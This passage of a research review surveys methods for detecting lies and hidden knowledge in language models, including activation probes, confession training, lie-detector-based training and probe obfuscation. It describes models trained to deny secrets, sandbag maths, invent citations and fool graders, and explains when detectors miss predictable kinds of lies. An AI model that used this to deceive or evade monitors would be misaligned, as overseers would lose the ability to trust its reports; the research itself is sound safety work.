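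Mallen and colleagues also built an alarm that flags unusual probe scores without trying to give the right answer. They recorded the scores that probes at every layer gave to Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the scores for a new question departed from this pattern. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The researchers suggest a use similar to the backdoor example. A model trained on some poor code may write insecure programs whenever a request resembles that code. Developers could train a probe on programs whose security they are sure of, then use it to check the doubtful ones.

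These results show that a model can still represent a correct answer while it writes a wrong one. But this was a favourable case for probes. A short round of fine-tuning had added each mistake to a model that could often answer correctly, and the mistake was triggered by a single word, "Bob". Anyone who knew this could have replaced "Bob" with "Alice" and asked again. The wrong answers also weren't necessarily lies. Some of the prompts asked whether Bob thinks a city is a capital, and a model that answers with Bob's opinion is being honest.

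### Checking that the model believes what it denies

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that most dishonest models have a problem of this kind. Drawing on the study of animals, they contrast an opossum, which plays dead by reflex, with a poker player, who bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude. Developers worry most about models that deceive as the poker player does, but a model that errs whenever it reads a certain word may be more like the opossum. A detector that catches one kind of behaviour may miss the other, because the two may have little in common inside the model.

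Role-play also makes the labels doubtful. One widely used honesty test casts the model as a secret agent who must tell the President whether a secure facility has been breached. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the President that all was well, but it also described its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. In another test, the user says that a correct answer will help them build a biological weapon and tells the model to reply with a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. Anyone who looked only at the letter would have labelled the response a lie, even though the model did not hide the error.

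A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. They found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this, whereas a request to stop role-playing almost always ended the secret agent role-play. If Gemini really believed it was Qwen, it was being honest when it said "I am Qwen", even though the statement was false.

To find out what a model believes, testers can change the situation and see whether its behaviour changes as the belief would predict. Observing the model act on the belief is even better evidence. This is difficult with a chatbot, because it can only act by writing text, and when two of its statements conflict, it isn't obvious which to trust.

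The secret can also be something the model has to work out. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. Methods that used only the model's text and methods that used its activations both recovered the word. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that such a model may only have learned which hints to give, without representing the word internally. They surveyed seven families of openly available dishonest models and, in most of them, found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to hold.

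Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, then built 13 models with better evidence. For each one, they wrote instructions describing a secret. In one set, they told the model that its user was a woman, and that it should use this fact wherever it was relevant but deny knowing it. They had a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters answer about 2,000 questions under these instructions, and GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the responses. They then fine-tuned Qwen on the corrected responses, leaving out the instructions, so that the secret became part of the model.

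If a user asks this model to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes *contente*, the feminine form. If the user asks whether it thinks they are male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny it, then replies that it has no information about their gender. Other models in the set invent citations in answers about AI safety, or deliberately do badly on mathematics questions asked in English.

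The researchers discarded any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. Such reasoning is weak evidence on its own, because the models had trained on it and might have been reciting it. So the researchers also gave the models unfamiliar tasks where the secret mattered but nobody asked about it. Among the models with a secret about gender, one version of Qwen acted on it in 60% of cases and a newer version in 78%. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, including puzzles presented as interview questions for a hedge fund. By comparison, an earlier model that was supposed to believe its user was female assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

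Smith and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues both acknowledge a circularity in this kind of testing. To show that a model believes what it denies, testers have to detect the lie somehow, so the tests leave out any lie that no existing method can expose.

### Detectors on prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors, first on models instructed to lie and then on the 13 models trained to lie. Only one detector uses activations alone. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it doesn't flag. Guessing would score 0.5.

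| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the reasoning and the reply | 0.95 and 0.97 on the two original Qwen models | 0.82 |
| Apollo probe | Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations as the model answers yes or no to that question | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

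Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on prompted lies from more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. So greater capability doesn't by itself make lies harder to detect, at least when the model is instructed to lie.

Lies that models had been trained to tell were much harder to detect, and the detectors failed for different reasons. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did badly on this kind of secret even without training, when the original model was only instructed to hide the user's gender. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in that test, so its lower score on the trained models seems to come from the fine-tuning itself. This is worrying because a strong model's reasons for hiding a backdoor would probably come from its training too.

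Part of the problem was the threshold, which the researchers set to flag 1% of ordinary replies for every detector except the judge. On the trained models, the Apollo probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, so it usually scored lies above honest replies, but that threshold no longer separated them. Cooney and colleagues had earlier repeated the study that introduced this probe and found a discrepancy in how the study's code set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of lies caught from 96% to 73%.

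The judge's clear lead is partly an artefact of how the responses were selected. The researchers kept only responses in which the written reasoning revealed the secret, and the judge read that reasoning. It would have much less evidence if the model did not reveal its reasoning. On Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that writes no separate reasoning, the judge scored 0.53 on prompted lies, while the Apollo probe scored 0.84.

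### Asking the model whether it lied

In late 2025, Anthropic researchers tested plain questioning more directly, on 32 models with different kinds of dishonesty. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* (2025) reports that asking a model whether its own earlier statement was truthful gave an AUROC of 0.82. The best method the researchers found, which scored 0.88, also asked the model about its statement, but only after fine-tuning it to respond honestly to prompts that encourage deception. Probes for truth and pushing the activations towards honesty both did worse than these simple methods.

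The same fine-tuning raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 52%. Adding a suitable prompt raised it to 65%, which still left about a third of answers dishonest. None of the fine-tuning examples concerned the secrets in the tests, so what the models learned applied beyond those examples.

Results from 2026 also favour asking the model. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained models to detect lies that open models had told. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, these detectors barely beat models that had only a prompt, and larger models with a prompt often did better. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective* describes trying hundreds of detectors on more than 30 datasets for a public lie-detection competition, which had one track for methods that use only text and another for methods that look inside the model. According to Al Zami and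 colleagues, the winner of the second track, where activations were available, scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

Asking works only if the model can report on itself reliably. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, which has no secret objective, 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden aims and training. It falsely confessed on four of them, including one that asked whether it had a hidden objective. They also asked 40 questions about each of four planted behaviours. Llama falsely confessed on seven or eight of the 40 for each behaviour, while two newer Qwen models did so on at most one. Many earlier experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, so some of their disappointing results may reflect that model's inability to report on itself reliably.

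### What activations add to the text

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much an outside auditor gains by seeing more of a model. They trained detectors on transcripts in which four open models judged whether statements were true, sometimes after being told to deceive. The first detectors used only the question and the reply. Later ones also used the probabilities of the words in the reply, and then the activations, one layer at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

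Goyal and colleagues always added the layer of activations nearest the output first. It raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer raised it by 0.01 or less. A detector with that one layer and 100 labelled transcripts scored 0.92, while a detector with 3,000 transcripts and no activations scored only 0.90. These results need not conflict with the finding that middle layers are best for reading Bob's suppressed knowledge. Any information that the layers share was credited to the layer added first. Goyal and colleagues were also detecting familiar lies, for which signs of the coming answer are useful.

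The comparison probably overstates what activations add, because the detectors without them received only a compressed count of the words and word fragments in each text, with no information about their order. A language model reading the same transcripts would have been a fairer baseline. The gain from activations also mostly applied to the kind of lie in the training data. With full access and all the transcripts, the average AUROC was 0.99 on familiar lies but 0.67 on new kinds. Detectors for two of the models did no better than chance when the model had picked a wrong answer to a hazardous question. More training transcripts usually made performance on new kinds of lies slightly worse, presumably because the detectors were learning more about one kind of lie rather than about lying in general.

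Activations have a clearer advantage when the text contains no evidence. Al Zami and colleagues, for example, could sometimes tell apart identically worded denials of knowledge. They also devised a good test of whether a detector uses more than the text. They took conversations in which a fine-tuned model had denied knowing the user's gender, and ran the same text through the original model, which has no such secret. If a detector separates lies from honest replies only with the fine-tuned model's activations, it must be responding to something that fine-tuning put there. On Llama, their direction for knowledge did only a few hundredths better than random directions would, and on Mistral it did no better than random.

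### Training a second model to read the activations

Each probe is trained to answer one question, which requires labelled examples. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the term in December 2025, building on an earlier method called LatentQA. An engineer could give the oracle the activations a strong model produced while reading the million lines of code, then ask whether the strong model had detected a backdoor.

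The oracle closely resembles the reporter in the diamond story and raises the same doubt. People know the answers to all its training questions, so it could be either a direct translator or a human simulator. Cooney and colleagues say that such tools could in principle reveal a belief that never shows in a model's behaviour, but that in practice it is hard to get sufficiently reliable and general evidence from them.

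*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model that shares the model's internal states and reports on them. In support, it cites studies in which models explained their own computations better than other models could. If a model has this privileged access, training it to report on itself may work better than training a separate model to interpret it. But whatever leads the model to hide something might also affect the persona.

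### Training the model to report on itself

The simplest version of this idea is to train a model to admit mistakes. Researchers at University College London and Google DeepMind fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 examples in which it admitted factual errors, as *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* describes. They then gave it hidden objectives in more complicated tasks and questioned it about them. Its F1 score for reporting whether it had a hidden objective rose from 0 to 0.98, where 1 means no missed cases or false alarms. The model now admitted to the objectives when questioned, but it still pursued them.

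The practice seems to help only if it includes cases where the model would otherwise be dishonest. The training had also made GPT-4.1 give wrong answers half the time before admitting it, and when the researchers left that part out, the benefit almost disappeared.

In OpenAI's version, which Joglekar and colleagues published in December 2025, the model writes a confession. After it finishes a task, it gets a separate message asking it to report whether it followed its instructions. Another model scores the report only for accuracy. This is meant to ensure that the model gets no reward for lying in the confession, even if it was rewarded for cheating on the task.

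In one experiment, a model had to write lines with a set number of words and learned to fool a weak grader about the count. As training went on, the grader caught fewer of the faulty answers, while the share that the model confessed to rose to nearly 100%. But the experiment had no comparison run without confession training, so the model might have made some of those confessions anyway. GPT-5 Thinking confessed fairly well before the training and only slightly better after it. The researchers examined confessions that were wrong and found no deliberate omissions before or after the training. The improvement may therefore come from more thorough reports, which are useful, rather than from greater honesty.

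Anthropic had tried something similar on its dishonest models. It marked off a section of the reply and, during training, rewarded that section only for honesty. The models lied there about the same things they had been trained to lie about elsewhere. None of the attempts to set the section apart worked better than making the model more honest in general.

Shenoy and colleagues introduced introspection adapters in 2026 to get models to report behaviours they learned in training. An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a model. Developers train it using many models with different planted behaviours, and they can grade the reports because they know what they planted. An adapter might get a model to report that it habitually inserts backdoors, but that report wouldn't tell developers whether a particular program written by another model contains one.

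One negative result is a reason to be careful about calling any of these methods honesty training. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training a model on examples of its own reasoning that ended in a true or a false final answer. The training changed the model's answers to unrelated questions about Chinese state censorship, but by the same amount whether the final answers in the examples were true or false. Researchers who had trained only on true answers might have credited the change to honesty.

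### When to look inside

If a capable model has reviewed the million lines, and nothing in its training or instructions gives it a reason to hide a backdoor, asking it is probably enough and a probe would add little. The engineer should ask in several ways and read the model's reasoning, where current models often write down what they are concealing. Asking is less reliable if the model is poor at reporting on itself, or if its training has rewarded it for denying what it knows.

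In those cases activations are worth reading, particularly when the model gives a denial with no reasoning. Mallen and colleagues point out that a second source of information helps as long as it makes different mistakes from the first, so reading activations can help even if it is no more accurate than asking the model.

Lie detectors are more useful for choosing which verdicts to recheck than for deciding whether to trust a single verdict. Al Zami and colleagues tested six detectors at thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, and none caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. Suppose a detector with those rates checks 10,000 verdicts of "no backdoor", of which 100 are lies. It flags 47 lies and 99 honest verdicts, so engineers can find nearly half the lies by rechecking 146 programs. But if an engineer has just one program and thinks the model is equally likely to be lying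 or honest, a verdict that the detector doesn't flag still has about a 35% chance of being a lie, down from 50%. Cooney and colleagues likewise think that lie detectors could plausibly contribute to a wider audit, but are far from supporting claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that the model believes this".

These figures all come from lies that the testers could recognise, because they knew the right answer or had planted the secret. When a model knows more than its testers, they have no independent way to tell which of its statements contradict its beliefs, so they can't measure how many lies a detector misses. Smith and colleagues add that lying may have no single internal sign. A chess program that works by searching through moves may often play a certain kind of attack without containing anything that represents that attack. Lies might similarly come from many separate computations,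 and a detector that recognised some of them would miss the rest.

Testers could get a little closer to the case that matters by planting a backdoor that a panel of reviewers misses, training a strong model to deny it exists, and separately giving the model a task it can complete only by using the backdoor. If the model uses it, that is good evidence that it knows about the backdoor, and testers can then check whether questions or probes reveal that knowledge. But an engineer still has to think of the backdoor, so this test can't include one that only the model could have found.

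## What happens when the honesty signal becomes a training target

A detector that correctly judges 95% of ordinary answers can misjudge most of the answers found by searching for ones it scores highly. This matters for the more ambitious of the two uses Burns and colleagues foresaw, which is to train a code-writing model by rewarding it for programs that an honesty model rates as free of backdoors.

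An honesty signal is robust to a given amount of optimisation if selecting answers, or training the model, for higher scores also yields more honest answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines over-optimisation as the point past which raising the measured reward lowers the true reward. People can optimise for the signal in three ways, and how soon they reach that point depends partly on which one they use.

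*Selection* means drawing many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. It leaves the model unchanged. Suppose one program in 1,000 has a backdoor that the honesty model fails to detect, and these programs happen to score higher than any clean one. Then the highest-scoring of 1,000 programs has a 63% chance of containing such a backdoor. If the undetected backdoors scored the same as clean programs, the chance would be 0.1%, the same as for a single program. So whether the signal's mistakes get the highest scores matters more than how often the signal is wrong.

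*Training on the score* uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Over many small steps, the model can come to give answers that the original model would almost never have written.

*Training through the activations* is possible when the signal is a probe on the model in training. The training algorithm can then also change the activations that an answer produces, and with them its score. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate the two effects in one formula. If a probe gives an answer a the score s, and c(s) is the penalty for that score, the penalty changes with the model's weights at the rate

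E[c(s) · ∇ log π(a)] + E[c′(s) · ∇s],

where E is an average over answers, π(a) is the probability that the model writes a, and ∇ is the rate of change with respect to the weights. The left-hand term changes which answers the model writes. The right-hand term changes the score of an answer that stays the same. Developers can leave out the right-hand term, but the scores may still drift, because the activations change as the model learns. Reading the scores from a frozen copy of the original model prevents this drift.

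### How far people can push a score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a reward model's score is used to select responses or to train the model that writes them. They studied general human preferences, not honesty. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced them with the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" score. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two responses the gold model scored higher. Then they optimised responses for a proxy's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

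They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / original probability) over the answers that the optimised model gives. For selecting the best of n answers it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd) for selection, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

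R starts at 0. The constant α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, selection would raise the gold score until d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. With more answers than that, the proxy score would keep rising while the gold score fell.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for selection after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons reduced over-optimisation. The proxies did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Penalising KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though this may depend on the training settings.

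Random noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. The share of any gain in the proxy score that is real is then

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the variances are equal, half the gain in the proxy score is real. The proxy overstates the improvement, but the gold score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they saw in the gold score mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained only on cases where longer answers are better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. As with mistakes in labels, the harm comes from systematic errors rather than random ones.

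Their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can. The gold score also came from another model, so the experiment leaves out any difference between what labellers prefer and what is true. If reviewers never notice a certain kind of backdoor, a gold score based on their judgement could keep rising while the programs became more dangerous.

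The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard.

Aouad and colleagues later worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If people have made M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K, the average improvement is at most

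σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation adds nothing to this limit and risks over-optimisation. Suppose p is 1%. With 1,000 comparisons the logarithm is about 3.0, which selecting the best of 56 answers already uses up. With 300,000 comparisons it is 8.7, and the limit is 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to 4.7σ.

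In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. This is discouraging for honesty because correct labels on well-hidden backdoors are scarce, and collecting ten times as many would allow only slightly more optimisation.

### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested an honesty signal. They built about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. An answer counted as deceptive if the conversation so far directly contradicted it. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

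The experiment imagines a company with two kinds of reviewer. Careful reviewers recognise lies but are expensive. Cheap reviewers prefer the deceptive answer unless somebody warns them. The company proceeds as follows:

1. It uses correct labels on 5% of the examples to train a lie detector, which is a logistic regression probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.
2. It runs the detector on the other answers and sends the ones it flags to a careful reviewer.
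3. It gives an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1.
4. It turns these rewards into choices between the two answers in each pair, and trains the model on the choices.

In step 4, the probability that a lie beats the truthful answer is

e^(reward of lie) / (e^(reward of lie) + e^(reward of truth)).

An undetected lie therefore wins 73% of the time and a detected lie about 12%. The paper's text gives 5% for detected lies, but that would require the rewards to differ by 3 instead of 2.

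Cundy and Gleave compared two training algorithms, GRPO and DPO. GRPO is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers it has just written. The model writes eight answers to a question, a reward model trained on the choices scores them, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. DPO is off-policy, meaning that the model trains only on the existing pairs of answers. Neither algorithm passed gradients through the detector, which affected only the labels.

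GPT-4o then judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive. It had agreed with human judgements 91% of the time. The table gives results for three of the models on 100 questions.

| Training | Lies that the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Before this training, Llama gave deceptive answers 22% of the time, often because the background facts described outsiders forcing the assistant to lie. So the same procedure could make a model much more or much less honest.

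Of the three factors that favoured honesty, the detector's accuracy had the clearest effect. With GRPO, over 85% of answers were deceptive in some runs where the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, and the change between mostly honest and mostly deceptive models was abrupt.

Training with DPO, which involves less exploration, also reduced deception. Fewer than 25% of answers were deceptive at realistic detection rates, and the share rose gradually as the detector got worse. A model that tries many answers to the same question gets direct feedback on which ones get the most reward, whereas DPO provides only one fixed pair of answers per question. The drawback of DPO is that on-policy methods usually produce better models.

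The other factor was how close the trained model stayed to the original, which developers can control with a penalty on the KL divergence between the two. When the detector caught about 68% of lies, strengthening the penalty reduced deception towards zero, while at the weakest settings around 90% of answers were undetected lies. When the detector caught 91%, the penalty made much less difference. This remedy depends on the original model being honest. Cundy and Gleave started from a chat model that its developer had already trained to be honest, and they caution that other starting points might give different results.

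Setting the detector to flag more answers catches more lies, but it also raises more false alarms. To catch over 99% of lies, this detector had to flag more than 10% of truthful answers. Careful reviewers can correct the false alarms if they check every flagged answer. A simpler version of the procedure skipped the reviews and counted every flagged answer as a lie. This avoided tens of thousands of reviews and worked about as well when the detector caught 80% to 90% of lies. Above 90%, deception seemed to increase again as truthful answers lost reward too, though these results are preliminary.

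The models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and size had no clear effect on deception. Larger models could make the procedure safer, since the detector's AUROC rose from 0.981 on a 1-billion-parameter model to 0.995 on a 70-billion-parameter one. But they might also learn more from the few lies that a good detector misses. In one experiment, Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model more precise information about the rewards, to imitate a more powerful reward model. The detector then had to catch about 75% of lies before the trained models became mostly honest, compared with about 60% with the ordinary reward model.

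### When telling the truth pays

The rewards suggest a much lower threshold. Suppose the detector catches a fraction d of lies, and catches them at random. A lie then earns −1 with probability d and 2 with probability 1 − d, which averages

−d + 2(1 − d) = 2 − 3d.

The truth earns 1, so it pays better when 2 − 3d < 1, which means d > 1/3. More generally, if an undetected lie earns u, the truth earns t and a detected lie earns c, the truth pays better when

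d > (u − t) / (u − c).

A harsher penalty lowers the threshold. If a detected lie earned −4 instead of −1, catching one lie in six would be enough.

Random spot checks catch lies this way, but they are expensive. Suppose a company has 120,000 answers, one in ten of them a lie, and can afford 18,000 careful reviews. If it picks answers at random, it catches 15% of the lies, and lying earns an average reward of 2 − 0.45 = 1.55. If it uses the same number of reviews to train a detector and check the answers the detector flags, it can catch 80%, and the average reward for lying falls to −0.4. Cundy and Gleave use a comparison like this to explain why developers would be tempted to train with a detector. The advantage lasts only while the model doesn't adapt to the detector.

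In the experiments, models trained with GRPO became mostly deceptive even when the detector caught well over a third of lies. Detectors miss some kinds of lie more often than others. Suppose four-fifths of the lies in the data are of kind A, and the detector catches 95% of those. The rest are of kind B, and it catches 10% of those. Overall, it catches 78% of lies, far above one third. A lie of kind A earns 2 − 3 × 0.95 = −0.85, so the model soon stops telling them. But a lie of kind B earns 2 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.7, which is more than the truth earns.

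Telling the truth is the better strategy here only if the detector catches more than a third of the lies of kind B. If it still catches 95% of kind A, its average detection rate must exceed 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.33, or about 83%. Predictable misses therefore raise the required average from 33% to 83%. If the detector could never catch lies of kind B, no improvement on kind A would make honesty the better strategy.

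The reward model also has to learn which lies the detector misses, because the model being trained receives only the reward model's scores. Cundy and Gleave found that when the detector caught around 60% of lies, their more powerful reward model correctly classified about 80% of the detected lies and 70% of the undetected ones. Out of 100 lies, it would then correctly label 28 of the 40 undetected ones, and mislabel at most 12 of the 60 detected ones as undetected. A model that told only lies labelled undetected would be caught at most 12 times in 40, or 30% of the time. Lying would still earn more reward on average than honesty, because that rate is just below the one-third threshold at which the two are equal.

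When the detector caught 88% of lies, there were few undetected lies to learn from, and the reward model recognised only about 35% of them. Some of the honesty in those runs may therefore have come from the reward model learning little about the detector's mistakes, and might not persist with a reward model that learns faster. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes applies here, with the detector and the reviewers together as the evaluator. OpenAI's confessions change the incentive by rewarding the report separately from the task, but whoever grades the report can also make learnable mistakes.

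Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a similar threshold in a task that resembles the backdoor example. A model reads a short program and declares it correct or buggy. If it says "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and a checker can run the program to confirm this. Nothing can confirm "correct" in the same way, so that answer always earns a fixed reward b, even when it is a bluff. A confirmed bug earns r. If the model's reports of bugs hold up with probability p, honesty about buggy programs should pay when

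p · r > b, or equivalently pr/b > 1.

Before training, one of their code models gave a valid input for 73.5% of its bug reports, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b. They tested the rule on two code models, on logic puzzles and on school mathematics, where the bluff was to answer "I don't know". No run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Some runs just above 1 moved a long way towards bluffing before recovering, because training on correct programs also rewards the word "correct".

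Rewarding a model too generously for finding bugs can make it reject correct programs. When pr/b was 3, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. Developers who reward a model too much for demonstrating backdoors might likewise end up with one that reports backdoors in clean programs.

The checker also helped in a way that the rule leaves out. It rewarded valid evidence, so p rose during training until the models passed the threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that gave the same average reward at the start of training but ignored whether the model's evidence was valid. On the logic puzzles, with pr/b at 0.95, all four models trained with the checker first became less honest and then recovered, giving the honest verdict in 68% to 85% of the cases where bluffing was possible. All four trained with the lottery ended up bluffing. These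 models had fewer than 4 billion parameters, and each code result comes from a single run. Still, the experiment supports rewarding evidence that people can check wherever such evidence exists. It isn't always available, because no single input can prove that a program has no backdoor, even though a working input proves that it has one.

### Training on a probe's score

Developers can also use lie detectors and probes to audit a finished model, but training against these tools could make them unreliable for that purpose. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". The 2026 experiments suggest that this risk depends on where developers read the score and whether they keep the probe up to date.

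Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce false claims by Google's Gemma-3-12B. A separate model with web search had labelled claims as supported or invented, and the probes learned to predict those labels. When the probes flagged a claim, the model could maintain, retract or correct it, and further probes scored the result. During training, these probes read the original model's activations, so the model in training could not change its scores by changing its own activations. When the system chose the best of 32 corrections each time, it produced 58% fewer false claims. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims before any correction. Most of the rest came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it.

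*Drop the Act* (2026) reports that a probe stayed accurate throughout training that used its scores. The probe detected reasoning that a model writes for show after settling on an answer. On programming problems, its AUROC remained 1.000 while such reasoning became less common. Fel and colleagues, who tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, likewise found that their original probe remained largely reliable when no gradient passed through its score. When gradients did pass through it, training could still reduce cheating on tasks, but the probe became much less accurate. A new linear probe fitted to the trained model could detect the cheating again.

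*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training in which the only pressure towards better behaviour came from a penalty based on probes of the model's activations. A second penalty kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones. When the probes stayed fixed, their penalty fell to zero, but the models still complied with harmful requests. A developer who looked only at the probe penalty would have concluded that the training had worked.

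The results were better when the researchers updated the probes after every training step, using the same labelled examples but the model's current activations. Harmful compliance fell substantially. They also used this method to train Qwen3-14B to be more honest. They tested the model on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that puts a model under pressure and checks whether its answer contradicts its stated beliefs. The model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the kind of probe, with little loss of general ability.

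Dishonesty also remained easy to detect. Probes fitted from scratch after training had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before. However, those probes were tested on the same kind of instructed lies used in training, so the result is weak evidence about other lies. The researchers also showed that fixed probes fail for harmful requests but did not show this for dishonesty, so it is unclear how much updating the probes contributed to honesty.

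Updating a probe resembles collecting fresh human preferences during ordinary training, because in both cases the new data keep the signal accurate on the kinds of answer the model now gives. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, retraining the reward model k times during training raises the final gold score by βd log k. But neither kind of update can correct mistakes in the labels.

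### Probes that training never targeted

A probe can also stop working when nobody trains against it. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), tested deception probes on models before and after reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. The training never used the probes' scores. According to Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the average AUROC of probes from outside the task's domain fell to 0.376 across four models, with wide variation between models (standard deviation 0.261). Bottman and Oblomkov add that new probes for the task itself, fitted after training, could still separate honest code from code that cheated. New probes for deception in general did much worse.

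An AUROC below 0.5 could mean that the model has stopped representing the truth, or that training has hidden it. In a September 2026 reply, Jayabahu offers another explanation, that the probe never measured truth.

The argument uses a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and lie to a rival.

| Who asks | True bit | Prescribed answer |
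|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, so a probe fitted only to those conversations could have learned either one. Mallen and colleagues' probes trained with Alice in the prompt are ambiguous in the same way. With rivals, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1, and a probe that has learned the prescribed answer perfectly will score 0 for truth.

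Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe fitted only to conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them. Each prompt assigned new letters to the two possible answers, so a probe could not succeed by always looking for the same letter.

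The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the better probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies. A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may only be reading a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. When Gemma was instructed to lie to rivals in this version, probes could still read the bit from its deeper layers, with an AUROC of 1.000, but did no better than chance in the first 16 layers. However, none of three attempts at reward training produced a model that played the harder version properly. The backdoor case is more like the harder version, because the prompt doesn't state whether the program has a backdoor.

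Jayabahu didn't repeat Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments and doesn't dispute their results. The reply shows that a below-chance score doesn't by itself mean the model no longer represents the truth, but it doesn't show that this explains why their probes failed. The explanation also doesn't fit every probe on a deceptive model. Two models in the game gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit's value, yet probes fitted only to allies still scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals.

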